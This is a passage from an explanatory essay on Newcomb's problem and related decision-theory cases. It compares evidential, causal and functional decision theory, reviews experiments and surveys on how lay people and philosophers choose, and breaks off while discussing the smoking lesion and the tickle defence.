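# How far intuitions about predicted, simulated and copied agents can be trusted in decision theory

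## Newcomb's problem and the theories it is used to test

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. In most of its theories, each possible outcome has a number for how good it is, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The theories differ on which probability to use. Some use the probability of the outcome *given that* the agent acts in a certain way, while others use the probability that the act would *bring the outcome about*. The difference hardly ever matters in everyday life. For example, studying for an exam makes a student more likely to pass, and it is also evidence that the student will pass.

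To tell the theories apart, philosophers need cases in which an act is good evidence of something it does not cause, and they have had to invent most of them. Usually someone has predicted or simulated the agent's choice, or a second agent is a copy of her. The philosopher asks what the agent should do, and the answer, or verdict, counts for or against a theory. Newcomb's problem is the best known of these cases.

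### The set-up

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, came up with the problem in 1960 but never published it. Benford, who worked with Newcomb, reports with Wolpert in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend, Martin Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in 1969, and so many philosophers replied that the *Journal of Philosophy* used the word "Newcombmania".

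In Newcomb's problem, a predictor examines an agent and forecasts what she will choose. She then faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The contents are set before she starts to deliberate, and nobody can change them afterwards. She knows everything about the arrangement except what the forecast was.

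| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked his readers only to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers put a number on it, and the number needs a definition. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines the predictor's accuracy, *R*, by

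$$\Pr(S_1 \mid A_1) = \Pr(S_2 \mid A_2) = R$$

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the events that the agent takes one box or two, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the events that the predictor forecasts one box or two, and the upright bar means "given". So *R* is the probability that the forecast matches the choice, given the choice made, and it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two.

Neal also states several conditions that most versions of the problem leave out. The agent cares only about money, and twice the money is worth twice as much to her. She plays once, so she has no reputation to build. She has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, which matters because her earlier thinking might have influenced the forecast. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future. Nothing the agent knows about herself should change her estimate of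 *R*. If she were from Paris and had learned that the predictor does badly with Parisians, she would be facing a different problem. Nozick added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random.

### Two principles that pull apart

Nozick saw a good argument on each side. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's *Scientific American* column of March 1974, includes Nozick's own restatement of both. The first is based on expected utility. If an agent takes both boxes, the predictor will almost certainly have predicted it and she will get $1,000, whereas if she takes only the opaque box, she will almost certainly get $1,000,000, so she should take only the opaque box.

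The second argument appeals to dominance, the principle that one should take an option if it is better than the alternative whatever the state of the world. The million is either in the box or it isn't. If it is, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. In both cases she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

The dominance argument for two-boxing depends heavily on how one divides up the states of the world. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) describe a different division, without changing the boxes, in which the two states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". If the predictor is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Neither option dominates under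 this division.

Dominance reasoning can also go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass or fail an exam, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he therefore should not study. He ignores that studying changes his odds of passing. An obvious repair is to allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act one chooses. In Newcomb's problem they differ, so on this rule the agent maximizes expected utility instead and takes one box.

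Nozick considered this repair and rejected it because of another case. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also produces a leaning towards scholarship. T had no such gene. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young, so he signs up for baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was, and it has no influence whatever on who his father was. The gene is a common cause, an earlier factor that lies behind both the career and the disease. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether an act influences the state, and that a merely statistical link between them is no reason to give up dominance. (He conceded in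 1969 that the example has a flaw, since the man's *preference* for scholarship ought to tell him as much about his genes as his choice does.)

### Three theories and their calculations

The expected utility argument belongs to evidential decision theory (EDT), on which one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being done. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had worked out a theory of this kind in 1965. Its formula for the value of an act *a* is

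$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \mid a)\, U(o_j)$$

The *o*ⱼ are the possible outcomes, *U*(*o*ⱼ) is the utility of an outcome, and *P*(*o*ⱼ | *a*) is the agent's probability for that outcome given that she does *a*. Σ denotes the sum over all outcomes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises the theory as "Choose the action with the best news value."

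Take *R* = 0.9 and let a dollar be one unit of utility. Given that the agent takes one box, there is a 0.9 chance that it is full:

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.1 \times 0 = 900{,}000$$

Given that she takes both, there is a 0.1 chance that the opaque box is full:

$$0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$$

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and the predictor could be far worse without changing that. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever 1,000,000*R* exceeds 1,001,000(1 − *R*) + 1,000*R*, which simplifies to *R* > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. The reason is the size of the prizes, since a million is so much larger than a thousand that a slight correlation with it outweighs the sure gain. (The formula does need the agent to give each act some chance of happening. If she is already certain that she will take one box, the probability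 of anything given that she takes two is undefined.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) grew up largely in response to Newcomb's problem. Robert Stalnaker proposed the central idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. On this view one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

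$$EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \mid do(a))\, U(o_j)$$

The only new symbol is *do*(*a*). It tells the agent to imagine reaching into the world and setting her act to *a*, then to recompute everything that the act causes and leave everything else as it was. Lewis got to the same place in Newcomb's problem without *do*. In his version the agent lists the hypotheses *K*ᵢ about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does, and averages over them:

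$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(K_i)\, U(K_i \,\&\, a)$$

What makes this causal is that *P*(*K*ᵢ) is her plain probability for the hypothesis, with no "given *a*" attached.

Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If *p* is her probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* to her and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever the values of *p* and *R*. The predictor's accuracy can still affect how much she expects to win. If she is sure that she will take both boxes and *R* is 0.9, then *p* is 0.1 and she values two-boxing at $101,000, as an EDT agent would. The two agents disagree only about one-boxing, which she values at $100,000 and the EDT agent values at $900,000.

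The third theory is much younger. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put forward as a rival to both, directs an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Its formula is CDT's with a different target for the intervention:

$$EU_{\mathrm{FDT}}(a) = \sum_j P\big(o_j \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)\, U(o_j)$$

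FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the decision procedure's output given the agent's beliefs *P*, a map *G* of what depends on what, and her observations *x*. A CDT agent imagines her body doing something different, whereas an FDT agent imagines the procedure giving a different output and everything that depends on that output changing too, including anyone else's accurate model of her.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but nobody would expect them to give different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a good predictor the same way, because its forecast depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's choice. If the procedure's answer is "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.9, and the agent expects $900,000. If the answer is "both", she expects $101,000. So she takes one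 box. EDT gives the same figures for different reasons, and the two theories recommend different choices in some other cases. If a lesion both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an FDT agent will smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her decision.

This approach leaves a gap in FDT's foundations. The map *G* has to include logical dependence as well as causal dependence, and FDT's inventors admit that they have no general method for constructing it. A well-functioning calculator could not give another answer to 6288 + 1048, so it is unclear what it means to suppose that it did. FDT's inventors also assume that the predictor works from some representation of the agent's reasoning, but whether it does may depend on the method of prediction.

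### How a verdict counts against a theory

People test a decision theory by considering a case and judging whether the act the theory recommends is right. Their judgement counts for or against the theory, and if they are firm enough that the act is wrong, they treat the case as a counterexample. For example, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, a 1984 Stanford dissertation, argues that dominance gives the rational answer in Newcomb's problem and that the problem is therefore a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection to *causal* decision theory is that it gives the wrong answer in the same problem. Because people disagree about the right answer, the problem is used as a counterexample to both theories.

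Defenders of a theory can always reject a verdict that counts against it. Causal decision theorists commonly grant that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers on both sides say a theory gets a case "right" without explaining what that means. He proposes an explicit measure of performance, which makes such claims checkable, though people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may also disagree about the measure.

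Nozick put another restriction on arguing from cases. Someone who finds a clear case that resembles a hard one cannot assume that the same answer applies to both, because whatever makes one clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. She must explain why the hard case is less clear, and her explanation must not provide such a reason. Nozick applied this restriction to his own example of the two possible fathers and to the readers who wrote in to defend one-boxing.

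Even a firm verdict may be worth little if the case is underdescribed. A predictor can be right 90 percent of the time because nine people in ten take both boxes and it forecasts two-boxing for everybody. One-boxers then never get any money, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Isaac Levi pointed out this kind of ambiguity in 1975, and defining *R* as a probability given the choice removes it. Wolpert and Benford think the problem goes deeper, because one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor settles how the forecast depends on the choice, and the agent settles how likely she is to make each choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor settles how likely each forecast is, and the agent chooses independently of it. Each answer is correct for its own game, and Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games cannot in general be combined. Neal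 objects that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the whole point of the story. He seems to be right that two-boxers don't need that game, because the CDT calculation assumes that the choice does not *cause* the forecast, which is compatible with any amount of correlation between them.

Even when a case is fully described, readers may answer a different question from the one asked. Some of the people who wrote to Gardner changed the case openly. One proposed selling the contents of the boxes to a bystander for $10,000 before choosing. Others would try to settle on one box while the predictor was still watching, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. It is harder to detect a change that the reader doesn't mention, such as doubting that the choice has no effect on the contents. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that the choice had no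 causal bearing on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out that it did. Let *q* be the agent's probability that, contrary to what she has been told, her choice controls whether the million is there. One-boxing then gains an expected $1,000,000*q* from that possibility and loses $1,000 overall, so CDT recommends it once *q* exceeds one in a thousand. A reader could therefore accept the story almost completely and still one-box for purely causal reasons.

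Some verdicts on Newcomb's problem come from something other than a view about rational choice, so they are little use as evidence about CDT or EDT. Isaac Asimov told Gardner that he would take both boxes without hesitation, expecting to lose the million, as a vote for free will and an act of defiance toward God. Wolpert and Benford report that Newcomb himself would have taken one box, because he saw no sense in fighting a God-like being.

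People may also be swayed by influences they don't notice. Some think it matters a great deal whether the predictor is perfect or merely very good. Arif Ahmed argues in a 2015 paper that this reaction is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion, according to the abstract in PhilPapers' *Causal Decision Theory* bibliography. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise suspect that vivid detail and moral overtones push people towards opposite verdicts on cases with the same structure. They have a stake in this explanation, since the common verdict on one of those cases goes against FDT.

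## What people choose in Newcomb's problem, and how wording changes it

Nozick tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students before he published it. In 1969 he reported that nearly everyone found the answer obvious, but that they "seem to divide almost evenly" over which answer it was. Later counts have seldom been even. The share of one-boxers has ranged from about a fifth to about nine tenths, depending on who answers and how the question describes the predictor.

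### Early counts

After Gardner's 1974 column, 652 readers sent in their choices, and 483 of them (74 percent) would have taken one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) cautions against reading much into this, because the readers decided for themselves whether to write in and had just read an argument for each answer, so their choices partly reflected what they thought of those arguments. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. The sample was tiny, and Greene and colleagues suspect that some participants thought their choice could affect the past and change the prediction.

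Shafir and Tversky (1992) tried to rule out that thought in *Thinking through uncertainty* by using a computer program as the predictor. Their 40 participants had already answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, games in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the last question, whose wording Neal reprints, participants read that a program recently developed at MIT had been analysing their answers throughout the session and had now predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. Participants also read that, so far, 92 percent of the people who chose only Box B had found the 250 points in it, against 17 percent of those who chose both boxes.

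Given that record, under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points and two-boxing is worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points. Of the participants, 65 percent took only Box B.

The program did not exist, and Neal doubts the participants faced a real Newcomb problem. The final question was worth about a dollar, so they had little reason to think hard about it or to care only about the points. The whole session took about 40 minutes, and they may have felt they shouldn't take long. Nobody knows whether they thought the program's record applied to them in particular. Arif Ahmed worried instead that if participants supposed the program had detected their initial inclinations, they could detect those inclinations too, and their final choice would tell them nothing new about the contents of Box B. Even according to EDT, they should then take both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they supposed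 this.

### Quasi-magical thinking

Shafir and Tversky held that nobody has grounds for one-boxing once backwards causation is ruled out. They attributed the choices of the 65 percent who one-boxed to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as though they could influence something they don't believe they can. Tversky and George Quattrone had found similar behaviour in a 1984 experiment, in which people taking a medical test chose actions that would lead to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although the actions could not affect their health. Jane Risen, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, later argued that such behaviour is common among intelligent and emotionally stable adults. *The power of magical thinking* (Medical Xpress, 2015) gives the example of sports fans who wear a lucky shirt on game day even though they know it does nothing.

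Shafir and Tversky also interpreted one-boxing as a failure to think through the possible states of the world one at a time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma part of the session, some people cooperated when they did not know what the other player had done, although they would have defected if they had known, whether the other player had cooperated or defected. Similarly, a one-boxer might choose both boxes if she supposed that the opaque box was full, and also if she supposed that it was empty, but not consider either case because she does not know which is true.

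Both explanations assume that one-boxing is a mistake. But an evidential decision theorist takes one box because she thinks the correlation is itself a reason to do so, not because of any magical belief, tacit or otherwise. She makes the same choice as someone who vaguely feels that she can make the money appear, so we can't tell from the 65 percent figure how many participants were thinking magically.

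It can't show how many had evidential intuitions either. According to Greene and colleagues, the philosopher Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that anyone facing the problem should give at least a little credence to her choice affecting the boxes' contents, and a little is enough for CDT itself to recommend one box. (The credence must exceed 20/250, or 8 percent, with Shafir and Tversky's prizes, and one in a thousand with the standard prizes.) Ninan also pointed to medical cases, in which an act is a symptom of a disease but not a cause of it. These have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but people don't feel drawn to the act that would be good news. If evidential reasoning were behind one-boxing, people should feel drawn to that act in the medical cases too.

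### A predictor with no track record

Telling how much of the one-boxing in these studies is a response to the prediction requires a comparison group that faces the same boxes with no predictor. Naito and Shirado (2026) included one in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing, and participants kept what they won. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled Box B accordingly. For the others, a random device determined the contents. Naito and Shirado told nobody how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions.

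In the first study, 41 of 100 people took one box when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, and 26 of 100 did so with a random wheel. The gap was wider in the second study, which had 601 participants. With the AI, 45 percent took one box, or 42 percent if they had first answered a chatbot's questions about how they make decisions. With the random device, 15 percent did. So believing that their choice has been predicted makes more people one-box. But 15 to 26 percent gave up a guaranteed dollar when nothing predicted their choice, even though they had passed a comprehension check. They may have been confused, gambling, or not paying much attention. The older studies had no random condition for comparison, and their totals probably include some such people.

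Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, but Neal thinks he was wrong. The second study supports Neal's view. People facing the AI estimated on average that it would match their choice 62 or 63 times in 100, and more than 40 percent of them one-boxed. The support is stronger because the prize was $3 against $1, which is much less tempting than $1 million against $1,000.

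EDT doesn't explain their choices very well, though. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected value only if

$$3R > 1 + 3(1-R), \quad \text{that is, } R > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

An evidential agent with the average participant's opinion of the AI would take both boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differ in how far they treat their final choice as the one they were always going to make. Someone who sees it that way will take her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, rather than thinking she can still depart from the prediction. Naito and Shirado did not measure this tendency directly, but inferred it from a statistical model of the choices, in which a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning fitted slightly better than evidential reasoning alone.

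The participants' own explanations do not always fit a decision theory. One reasoned that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, the only way to earn the most was to "commit fully to Box B", which is a good statement of the evidential argument. Others took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict that they would play safe and take both boxes, and they wanted to do the opposite. That makes no sense under any theory, because if the AI had predicted that they would take both, Box B was empty and taking it alone paid nothing.

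Naito and Shirado then replaced the boxes with three stories about everyday decisions, which they gave to 303 people. In one, a company has predicted whether a job candidate will interview elsewhere, and has made her an offer only if it predicted that she won't. Its decision is final, and another equally attractive company now invites her to an interview. Across the three stories, people chose the equivalent of one-boxing 11 percent of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 27 percent when an AI had, and 37 percent when a human expert had, so the effect is evidently not limited to AI predictors. One participant would decline the interview because she didn't want to "jeopardize" the offer, although she had been told that nothing she did could affect it. She seems to have actually believed that she could influence the offer, so her reasoning was hardly even quasi-magical.

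In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For half of the participants, the AI predicted two-boxing every time, so Box B was always empty and anyone who took it alone got nothing. One-boxing declined over the rounds, but 31 percent still took only Box B in the fifth.

### A majority that reversed

Greene and colleagues wanted to use larger samples than the early studies, avoid mentioning the arguments, and check that people understood the case. They also removed the boxes, following a version by the philosopher James Joyce. The participant imagines being on a game show whose host offers her $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether she will take it. If the machine predicted that she would refuse, the show put $1,000,000 in her bank account beforehand. Otherwise, the show put in nothing. The machine has made two million predictions without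 an error. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing.

For their first experiment, Greene and colleagues recruited 343 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 244 for failing to follow instructions, failing attention checks or getting a comprehension question wrong. Of the 99 who remained, 84 (84.8 percent) one-boxed, as the researchers had expected.

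The second experiment had the opposite result. Greene and colleagues recruited 320 Americans and excluded 228 for the same kinds of failure. Of the remaining 92, 61 (66.3 percent) two-boxed. The story had one added sentence, which explained that the machine collects information about the participant before she arrives and uses it to predict what she will do. This was meant to discourage the idea that the machine gets its information from the future. The comprehension questions also changed. In the first experiment, two questions asked what the participant would receive if the machine had correctly predicted that she would refuse the money, or that she would take it. The second experiment had four questions and also covered what happens when the machine is wrong. It also recruited participants through a different website, Prolific.

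Three things changed at once, so we can't tell which of them reversed the majority. Greene and colleagues think it was mainly the questions. The added sentence alone seems unlikely to explain so large a shift, because Shafir and Tversky had also told participants that the predictor worked from earlier data, and most of them still one-boxed. Asking only about the cases where the machine is right may lead people to forget the others, whereas asking about all four brings out that the million is either in the account or not, whatever they do now. This fits Shafir and Tversky's idea that one-boxers fail to think through the states one at a time, because the four questions make them do so.

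This account is plausible, but the comparison with 1992 is loose, since that study differed in stakes, story and participants. Users of the two websites may also differ in relevant ways. And the exclusions could have produced some of the shift without anyone changing their mind. Greene and colleagues excluded 71 percent of recruits in each experiment, but the screening questions in the second also required participants to work out what happens when the machine is wrong. If people inclined to one-box are more likely to get those questions wrong, stricter screening removes more of them. The excluded participants' choices would help to settle this, as would an experiment that tried both wordings with both sets of questions on both websites.

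It also isn't obvious which set of questions is neutral. Greene and colleagues worry that asking two questions nudges people towards one-boxing. A one-boxer could object that asking four nudges people towards two-boxing, because it gives equal prominence to two outcomes that have never happened in two million predictions.

Greene and colleagues conclude that people tacitly assume very strongly correlated things are causally connected, and that they two-box when something disrupts this assumption. They use this against an argument for EDT, which says that most people one-box and a good theory should vindicate them. Their results do undermine the argument's premise, because most people one-boxed in only one of their two samples. They also say that ordinary intuitions agree with CDT, which recommends taking one box where the choice affects the money and both where it doesn't. The evidence for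 this is much weaker, because it requires the one-boxers to have believed, at some level, that refusing the thousand would bring about the million, and the study's comprehension questions didn't test for that belief.

### Preferring an act as news and as a choice

Another part of the same experiments makes it harder to think of the two-boxers as causal decision theorists. Jeffrey, whose theory was an early form of EDT, saw no difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it as something to do, since the agent makes the news herself. Causal decision theorists think the difference is crucial. Joyce calls an act's value as news its auspiciousness and its value as a choice its efficacy. Learning that one has one-boxed would be good news, because it would mean that one is almost certainly rich. But one-boxing does nothing to put the money in the box, so it is auspicious without being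 efficacious. Joyce thinks this is why people feel torn in Newcomb's problem, and he holds that they should decide by efficacy.

So a reflective two-boxer should take the thousand but hope to hear that she refused it. Greene and colleagues tested this by asking participants to imagine waking up after a hard night out, briefly unable to remember what they had decided, and to say which decision they would prefer to learn they had made.

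| Experiment and choice | Would prefer to learn they two-boxed | Would prefer to learn they one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 15 two-boxers | 9 | 6 |
| First experiment, 84 one-boxers | 8 | 76 |
| Second experiment, 61 two-boxers | 56 | 5 |
| Second experiment, 31 one-boxers | 1 | 30 |

In the second experiment, 92 percent of two-boxers would have been happier to learn that they had two-boxed than that they had one-boxed. Given the machine's record, that amounts to preferring news of $1,000 to news of $1,000,000. Greene and colleagues conclude that two-boxers without philosophical training generally don't distinguish news from choices, and that something else must explain why they two-box.

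Participants may also have simply stood by the choice they had just made, or they may not have believed in the machine. If a participant thinks it predicts no better than a coin toss, learning that she took the thousand is good news to her, and her two answers are consistent. But then she rejects the evidence, whereas Joyce grants that the choice is strong evidence about the money and denies that this matters to what one should do. Asking participants how accurate they thought the machine was, as Naito and Shirado did, would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

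Paul Horwich, a philosopher at MIT, rejected CDT partly because it separates what one ought to do from what one ought to hope for. On his view, two-boxers need not make this distinction, and the participants who wanted to do the same thing they wanted to have done were not overlooking anything.

Greene and colleagues also tested whether future bias helps explain two-boxing. Many people are future-biased, meaning that they prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future. Two-boxers often say that the million is irrelevant because it is already in place or not, which sounds like the same indifference to the past. If it is, two-boxers should be future-biased more often than one-boxers. In the second experiment, 38 percent of two-boxers and 42 percent of one-boxers were future-biased in their answers to a separate story about a pill that causes days of pain or pleasure.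 There was no link in the first experiment either.

### Why most specialists take both boxes

Philosophers lean towards two-boxing, and decision theorists do so heavily. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31 percent of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards one box and 39 percent towards two. Among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, the figures were 21 percent and 73 percent. These figures exclude people who skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it. The sample of decision theorists is small, but sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce a majority that large.

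The reverse happened at LessWrong, an online forum whose founder, Yudkowsky, had long argued for one-boxing. In its 2012 member survey, 61.4 percent chose one box, 6.6 percent chose two, and the rest gave neither answer. Among those who picked a side, nine in ten LessWrong members were one-boxers, while nearly eight in ten decision theorists were two-boxers. Members volunteered for the survey, so it doesn't represent anyone beyond the forum, but it shows that a group of people who have thought about the problem can agree on the opposite answer to the specialists.

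The simplest explanation for why most specialists two-box is expertise. Decision theorists are the least likely to misread the case. They know that the choice cannot affect the contents of the box, and they have met the best arguments for taking only one. If lay one-boxers tend to confuse correlation with causation, we would expect fewer one-boxers among people trained to avoid that mistake. The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* was written by a convinced one-boxer, but it treats expert opinion as a reason to re-examine the view.

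But experts usually earn their authority by being right about things that others can check, as chess masters do by winning games. Nobody becomes an expert on Newcomb's problem by playing it, and anyone who did would find that one-boxers got more money. *Newcomb University*, a comic dialogue, parodies the situation by imagining "shock-avoidance experts" who are the only ones to stick their fingers into electrical outlets and get shocked, while children, animals and freshmen stay safe. Causal decision theorists can reply, as they do about the boxes, that someone has set things up to punish rational people. That may be correct, but it assumes that the experts are right about what is rational, so it can't show that they are.

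Selection into the field could also produce the majority. People who find the dominance argument compelling, and are astonished that half their friends disagree, may be more likely to study the problem than people who think that one should obviously take the million. Views do vary between philosophers in ways that have no clear connection with training in decision theory. At the better-known departments in the 2020 survey, philosophers of language favoured two boxes by 47 percent to 25, while specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy favoured one box by 41 percent to 29. But there were only 17 of these specialists, so two or three people could have reversed their result. Selection need not be a distortion, since the field may attract people who are good at thinking about decisions.

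The remaining explanation is that specialists have all learned the same argument. Philosophers developed CDT around the two-box answer, and a student who learns that one-boxers mistake correlation for causation will probably become a two-boxer whether or not the charge is fair. An earlier PhilPapers survey included 217 philosophy undergraduates, of whom 40 leaned towards one box, 35 towards two, and the rest towards neither. So students start out about evenly divided, unlike their teachers. The difference could come from training or from selection, because the undergraduates who become philosophers are not a random sample. To separate the two, someone would have to question the same students before and after a course in decision theory, and keep track of those who then left the subject.

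Even if training is the whole explanation, two-boxing could still be right. Students are more likely to accept a theorem after a teacher has shown them the proof, and this doesn't count against the theorem. But training would reduce how much weight the number of two-boxers deserves. If 35 decision theorists accept the same argument because they all learned it in the same way, their agreement adds little to the argument. The LessWrong majority deserves less weight for the same reason.

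The lay majority who two-boxed in Greene and colleagues' second experiment also give the specialists little support. A decision theorist who two-boxes for Joyce's reasons would be delighted to learn that she had taken one box, but only 5 of the 61 lay two-boxers would have preferred that news. The two groups therefore probably chose the same answer for different reasons.

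## Predictors that rely on statistics

The participants in these experiments learned little about how the predictor worked, so their choices depended partly on what they imagined. Specifying where the prediction comes from is one way to get a firmer verdict. The most ordinary method is to look at how similar people have behaved, as insurers do. This kind of correlation can exist without a predictor, as it does in the best-known case.

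### The smoking lesion

Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She thinks that smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people, but that smoking isn't what gives it to them. Instead, a lesion tends to produce both the habit and the disease. Among people with the lesion, and among people without it, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she will get cancer. Should she smoke?

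This version comes from Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed defends EDT but says that Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. The case has the same structure as Nozick's story of the two possible fathers, with the lesion as the common cause. CDT recommends smoking because it is better for Susan whether or not she has the lesion.

EDT seems to recommend the opposite. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 unit to Susan and getting cancer is worth −100, and that 80 percent of smokers get cancer but only 20 percent of non-smokers do. Smoking then has an expected value of 1 − 80 = −79, and not smoking has an expected value of −20. So EDT seems to tell her to give up a harmless pleasure because enjoying it would be evidence that she will get cancer. This looks like a more damaging counterexample to EDT than Newcomb's problem, where opinion is divided.

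### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT usually reply that Susan already has evidence about the lesion before she chooses. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. If she notices this desire, or "tickle", she can infer that she probably has the lesion, and she learns nothing more about it from whether she smokes. Suppose that 75 percent of people with her desire get cancer, whether they smoke or not. Smoking is then worth 1 − 75 = −74 and not smoking is worth −75, so EDT recommends smoking after all.

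Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, points out that this defence assumes that the lesion works through desire and that Susan knows what she desires. Bas van Fraassen challenged the first assumption with a version in which the faulty gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replied that Susan can then choose only whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply but sees no good reason for the second assumption. EDT requires people to choose what is best given their actual beliefs and desires, and they can do that without knowing what those are.

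In Schwarz's version of the case, the gene causes such an overwhelming desire to smoke that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Susan doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know this and can't tell how strong her desire is by looking inward. Everyone with the gene smokes, so if she refrains, she can be confident that she doesn't have it. She should refrain according to EDT but smoke according to CDT. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent.

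Ellery Eells extended the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. He argued that a common cause of the choice and the prediction can influence a rational person only through her beliefs and desires. Once she has thought carefully enough to know these, her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Skyrms found a problem with this argument by modelling how the agent's opinion changes as she deliberates. She leans more and more towards whichever act currently looks better. While she is undecided, her choice would be good evidence about the money, so she leans towards one box. The surer she becomes that she will take one box, the weaker this evidence gets, until it is no longer worth the $1,000 she would give up and she begins to lean back. Unless she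 started out nearly certain that she would take both boxes, she ends up stuck just short of certainty that she will take one. Huttegger drops one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds plausible models in which EDT leads her to take both. On his account, EDT and CDT conflict only when she expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

If the tickle defence works, EDT and CDT agree about the smoking lesion. The case is then no longer a counterexample to EDT but, as Ahmed recognizes, it also no longer tests the two theories against each other. Neal doubts that the defence explains the popular verdict, and suspects that people say Susan should smoke simply because smoking won't hurt her. That seems right, but the fact that people reach the verdict by causal reasoning doesn't count against EDT if EDT gives the same verdict.

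### A lesion that affects how people decide

Neal avoids the tickle defence by having the lesion affect the rule people use to make decisions. In his variant, everyone wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about smoking and cancer. People with the lesion tend to use a rule such as CDT, so they smoke, while those without it tend to use a rule such as EDT, so they abstain. Their desires don't reveal beforehand whether they have the lesion, so the decision itself gives them new evidence about it.

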